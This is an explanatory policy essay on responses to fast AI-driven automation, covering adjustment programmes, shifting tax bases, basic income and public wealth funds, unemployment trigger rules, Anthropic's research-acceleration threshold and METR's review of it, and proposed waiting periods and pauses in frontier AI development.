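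Other measures would make it easier to change occupation. About 24 percent of American workers hold a licence or certificate, and Anthropic proposes federal funding for states that recognise each other's licences or shorten the path to qualification. Better job-matching websites have had modest effects in careful trials. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, unemployment depends heavily on how well people search outside their own occupation, so even modest improvements could matter.

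Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning propose an adjustment programme for workers displaced by automation, modelled on the US programme for workers who lose jobs to foreign trade. It would start at about $700 million a year and grow or shrink with the number of people displaced. It would have to grow a lot in a fast scenario. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, unemployment in 2030 is about 8 percentage points higher than without AI, which is roughly 14 million more unemployed people at today's size of the labour force. The starting budget would provide $50 a year for each of them, and a $10,000 subsidy for each would cost $140 billion.

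Better data would help however fast automation proceeds, and would cost little compared with other policies. Anthropic wants more money for statistical agencies, a small government unit to track AI in each industry, and reporting requirements for AI companies, including itself. Amodei points out that governments have access to kinds of data that companies lack.

All the policies that help people find work assume that there is enough work. Anthropic concedes that if AI becomes a general substitute for people, there may be no realistic combination of retraining and job matching that would restore full employment. Some of these policies could then do harm, because they tie income more closely to having a job.

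### Why wage taxes would fall behind

Governments in advanced economies get most of their revenue from taxing labour income, and Korinek and Lockwood warn in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that this tax base may shrink just when the need for redistribution is greatest. The table shows the problem for a hypothetical government that taxes labour income at 30 percent and capital income at 10 percent. The second column of figures uses GDP and the labour share from the extreme scenario for 2030. In the last column, output doubles and labour's share falls to 20 percent.

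| | No AI | Extreme scenario | Output doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 132 | 200 |
| Labour income | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Revenue from labour | 18 | 18 | 12 |
| Revenue from capital | 4 | 7 | 16 |
| Total revenue as a share of GDP | 22% | 19% | 14% |

Revenue from taxes on labour falls whenever labour's share shrinks by a larger factor than output grows. In the last column it drops by a third, although the economy has doubled. Total revenue still rises because capital income grows so much. To keep revenue at 22 percent of GDP, this government would have to raise its tax on capital income to about 15 percent in the extreme scenario and 20 percent in the last column. The tax base shifts to owners of capital, and it is difficult to tax them without discouraging investment or driving profits abroad.

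Korinek and Lockwood recommend different taxes for different stages of automation. While people still do most of the consuming, governments can tax consumption. Owners of capital then pay when they spend their gains, while money they reinvest goes untaxed and keeps adding to growth. The usual tool is a value-added tax. Of the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, all but the United States already have one. Each firm subtracts the tax its suppliers have paid from the tax it owes on its own sales, so it has a reason to check that they paid. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so they also pay a larger share of it in tax unless the government returns some of the money to them.

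A tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI reads and writes, works like a consumption tax if it covers only sales to final users. A tax on computing power falls on investment instead, so it slows the growth that governments hope to share. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood stress this distinction between final services and productive capital. They argue that some reforms make sense now, while others would be counterproductive until AI is much more autonomous.

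Later, AI systems themselves might absorb a large part of the economy's resources, and taxing human consumption might no longer raise enough revenue. Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing the AI economy as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. Suppose the AI economy's resources grow by 20 percent a year before tax. A 5 percent annual tax on them would leave growth of 15 percent, and a 10 percent tax would leave 10 percent. The 5 percent tax would raise less revenue for the first 15 years and more after that. The right rate therefore depends on how much people prefer income now to income later.

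In *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, the Reason Foundation argues that the case for taxing computing power rests on overconfident predictions about decades of technological change. This is a good argument against introducing such a tax today, which Korinek and Lockwood don't propose, but a weaker one against deciding now what evidence would justify the tax.

Companies can also shift profits to tax havens. The tax expert David Gamage would limit this by allocating business taxes according to where a company's customers are and treating a multinational and its subsidiaries as a single firm. He would add a low tax on business wealth, since companies that can disguise their income may find it harder to also disguise their value.

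### Basic income and public ownership

In *Transformative AI*, a June 2026 lecture at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) argued that if labour loses its value, societies need ways to distribute income that don't depend on work. He named universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and universal basic capital, which gives everyone an ownership stake. Korinek spoke for himself and not for Anthropic, where he also works. Amodei suggests funding a basic income with taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax.

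Whether a country could afford this depends on how much AI adds to output. Suppose GDP per person would be $100,000 without AI. In the extreme scenario, owners of capital would receive about $32,600 more per person, and a 30 percent tax on that gain would pay everyone about $9,800 a year. In the modest scenario, the same tax would pay about $375. These figures assume that the tax doesn't reduce investment, although investors in Korinek and colleagues' model respond strongly to returns. A government that promised a large payment in advance could be unable to fund it, so the size of the payment should depend on the actual gains.

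Public ownership avoids some of this uncertainty, because the value of the public's stake rises and falls with AI companies' profits. OpenAI proposed a national wealth fund in an April 2026 policy paper, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The Decoder reports that OpenAI also wants higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on earnings from AI, and trials of a four-day week at full pay. In Britain, Emma Casey, Emma Rockall and Helena Roy have proposed an AI Bond, which would invest in the industries behind AI and spread the returns across the country.

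Tech Policy Press complains that the mechanisms of OpenAI's fund are vague and notes that the same document asks governments to expand the energy supply that AI needs. The complaint is fair, because the fund's effect depends heavily on who pays for the shares. If the fund buys them at the market price, the public gains only if AI companies do better than investors already expect. If companies give the shares away, the transfer amounts to a tax on their current owners.

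Anthropic prefers individual accounts. It would extend the existing ones beyond children, first to young adults and workers in exposed occupations, and let people use the money for retraining or relocation. The accounts can currently hold only index funds, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the framework, and the company would also allow shares in AI firms. Anthropic admits that the accounts would be slow to help. Even at a return of 20 percent a year, a $1,000 deposit would be worth only about $2,070 after four years. The accounts would therefore do very little for someone who loses a job in 2028, though they could matter a lot by the 2040s.

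Central banks can do less about job losses than governments, which can send money directly to the people affected. Korinek called monetary policy a blunt instrument for a fall in demand caused by disruption in particular sectors, because an interest rate applies to the whole economy.

### Trigger rules

A trigger rule sets out a response in advance and activates it when an indicator crosses a threshold. The United States has used one since 1970, when Congress created the Extended Benefits programme to lengthen unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment. Its triggers can respond late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests a reformed trigger that works automatically and identically in every state. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* goes further, proposing cash, training and wage insurance that would expand once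 AI disruption passes set thresholds.

Superexponential growth makes such rules more valuable because it leaves less time between a clear signal and a large effect. Suppose AI adds an eighth of a percentage point to unemployment today, and this effect doubles over the next year. Three doublings bring it to one point, the first clear signal, and three more bring it to eight points, about the effect in the extreme scenario. Under superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the last, so the rise from one point to eight is faster than the rise to one point.

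| Later doublings | Effect reaches 1 point | Effect reaches 8 points | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | Month 36 | Month 72 | 36 months |
| Each 20% shorter than the last | Month 29 | Month 44 | 15 months |
| Each 30% shorter than the last | Month 26 | Month 35 | 9 months |

Amodei says Congress can take several years to act. If Congress needed only two years from the first clear signal, help would arrive a year before the eight-point mark on the first path, nine months after it on the second and 15 months after it on the third. A rule already in law could start payments within months, provided the payment system works. During the pandemic, many states took months to implement emergency extensions because their computer systems were old. Replacing those systems is one of the more useful things a state can do now, and it would also help in an ordinary recession.

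The unemployment rate is easy to understand and is published every month, but it could miss a large shock. The extreme scenario has unemployment of 11.9 percent in 2030, which would activate Anthropic's second level. But in the version where wages adjust immediately, knowledge workers earn 42 percent less than they would without AI while only 2.6 percent of them are unemployed, so the rule would not activate any level. The substantial scenario would not activate one either, although labour's share of income falls by about four percentage points. Anthropic recommends also watching wages, labour force participation, underemployment and the labour share. A rule triggered by any one of several indicators would miss fewer shocks but raise more false alarms.

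Unemployment also rises for reasons unrelated to AI, as it did when it reached 10 percent in October 2009 and almost 15 percent in April 2020. This hardly matters for income support, because people who lose their jobs in an ordinary recession also need help. But a tax on computing power or a limit on AI adoption would have been useless in 2009 and might have slowed the recovery. Measures aimed at AI therefore need an indicator that responds to AI, such as job losses concentrated in the occupations that use it most.

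How sure a government should be before it acts depends on the cost of each mistake. If acting on a false alarm costs C and failing to act on a real one costs L, it should act once the probability of a real shock exceeds

C/(C + L)

If responding too late does four times as much harm as responding unnecessarily, a policy is worth triggering once the probability of fast automation exceeds 20 percent. Superexponential growth increases the harm from a late response because more damage occurs before the response takes effect. An unnecessary response does little harm if it provides benefits that end when unemployment falls, but much more if it creates permanent taxes or programmes that gain a constituency. This favours rules that switch policies off automatically as well as on.

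Warnings of fast automation could prove to be a false alarm. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, has reviewed 18 months of the company's economic research and sees no significant impact of AI in the United States so far. A month before that report, Amodei had written that lasting job loss might be an intrinsic property of the technology. Both statements can be right because they concern different periods, but a government that had already spent heavily to prepare for lasting job loss would have seen little benefit so far.

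### Company thresholds for faster research

The earliest warning could come from AI research itself, before any effect on jobs. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, includes a threshold for faster research. Cotra explains that under the version in force since July 2026, the company considers progress "dramatically accelerated" when it observes or expects AI capabilities advancing at twice the rate of the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

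Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up below twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Brinsa, METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In November, Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thinks it already has.

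Part of the disagreement is about the baseline. METR's main estimate of 1.9 is relative to the average pace before October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was 10 percent above the average, the factor falls to about 1.7. However, the policy also counts acceleration that the company expects, so it could apply before anyone has measured a doubling.

A more basic weakness is that Anthropic writes the rule, collects most of the evidence and decides whether the rule applies. Outside review helps. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. But readers still can't check evidence that Anthropic has removed. Mowshowitz backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that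 Congress subpoena it.

Google DeepMind has two thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for accelerating it. It says Gemini 4 Argon has reached neither. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives about a 31 percent chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing at least one before the end of 2027. Because each company defines and measures acceleration differently, two companies making the same progress could reach opposite conclusions. A common definition would make these thresholds much more useful to governments.

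### Delays and waiting periods

Anthropic has also begun to slow down slightly, delaying pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. He says the company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what people intend. He calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

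The delay probably has little effect on AI progress. The AI Futures Project estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start the later run with better methods and make up most of the lost time. A company can therefore give up a meaningful part of its commercial lead while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives.

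A waiting period acts more directly on the feedback loop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law under which a significantly more capable model could not help improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying a voluntary version of 14 days. Lifland gives these median estimates of the effect:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
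|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain. The second row also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The delay to white-collar automation is longer than the waiting period because the wait applies to each of several successive generations of AI.

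In Ord's terms, a waiting period sets a minimum generation time, which rules out a singularity but can still allow very fast growth. If each generation doubled efficiency, a 90-day wait would allow a 16-fold rise each year, and a 60-day wait would allow a 64-fold rise. A 14-day wait would barely limit growth because it allows 26 generations a year, although training each generation would also take time. Lifland values the 14-day experiment partly as practice and recommends a wait of more than 90 days.

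Amodei would also let regulators block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies can use for AI research, because he doubts that anyone can yet judge reliably whether a model is safe. A cap is easier to check, but better software would still speed up further research. In the research equation, halving computing power cuts the pace of progress by at most half, and progress still accelerates if the returns to research are above one.

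### Slowing down the loss of jobs

Policy can also slow the replacement of workers while AI keeps improving. Anthropic says it would support rules and incentives to do this if disruption reached the second level of its framework. These measures would have to cover every firm, because a firm that holds back alone loses business to the others.

In his lecture, Korinek gave a theoretical reason for this, from work with the economist Joseph Stiglitz. If compensating people who lose out cost nothing, a government would do best to let technology develop freely and share the proceeds. Because redistribution is costly, it is efficient to steer technology somewhat towards uses that raise the incomes of the lowest earners. But steering becomes less powerful and less desirable as labour's role in the economy shrinks, so it is a policy for the transition, which may be short if growth is superexponential.

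### A pause, and the case against one

The AI Futures Project wants governments to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland argues that making the risk from superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so the slowdown would need an international agreement. A pause would allow more time and show China that the United States is serious. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

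Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology and believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed that.

Delay would also have an economic cost. In the last year of the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15.4 percent instead of 2 percent. Delaying that year's gains by four months would leave output about 4 percent lower at the end of the year than without the delay. That is a modest loss for a policy that reduced a serious risk of catastrophe. If the acceleration turned out to be a false alarm, slowing down would sacrifice less growth, though it would also have been less justified.

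The argument about China is stronger against a long pause than against a short one. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. By Lifland's estimates, a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay white-collar automation by up to five months, which is less than that lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has room for reasonable precautions and adds that it has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills before Congress for this purpose, which include tighter chip export controls.

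A pause of several years would outlast the American lead in AI, so it would require an agreement with China, and no such agreement exists. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but that is a much smaller commitment than a joint limit on research.
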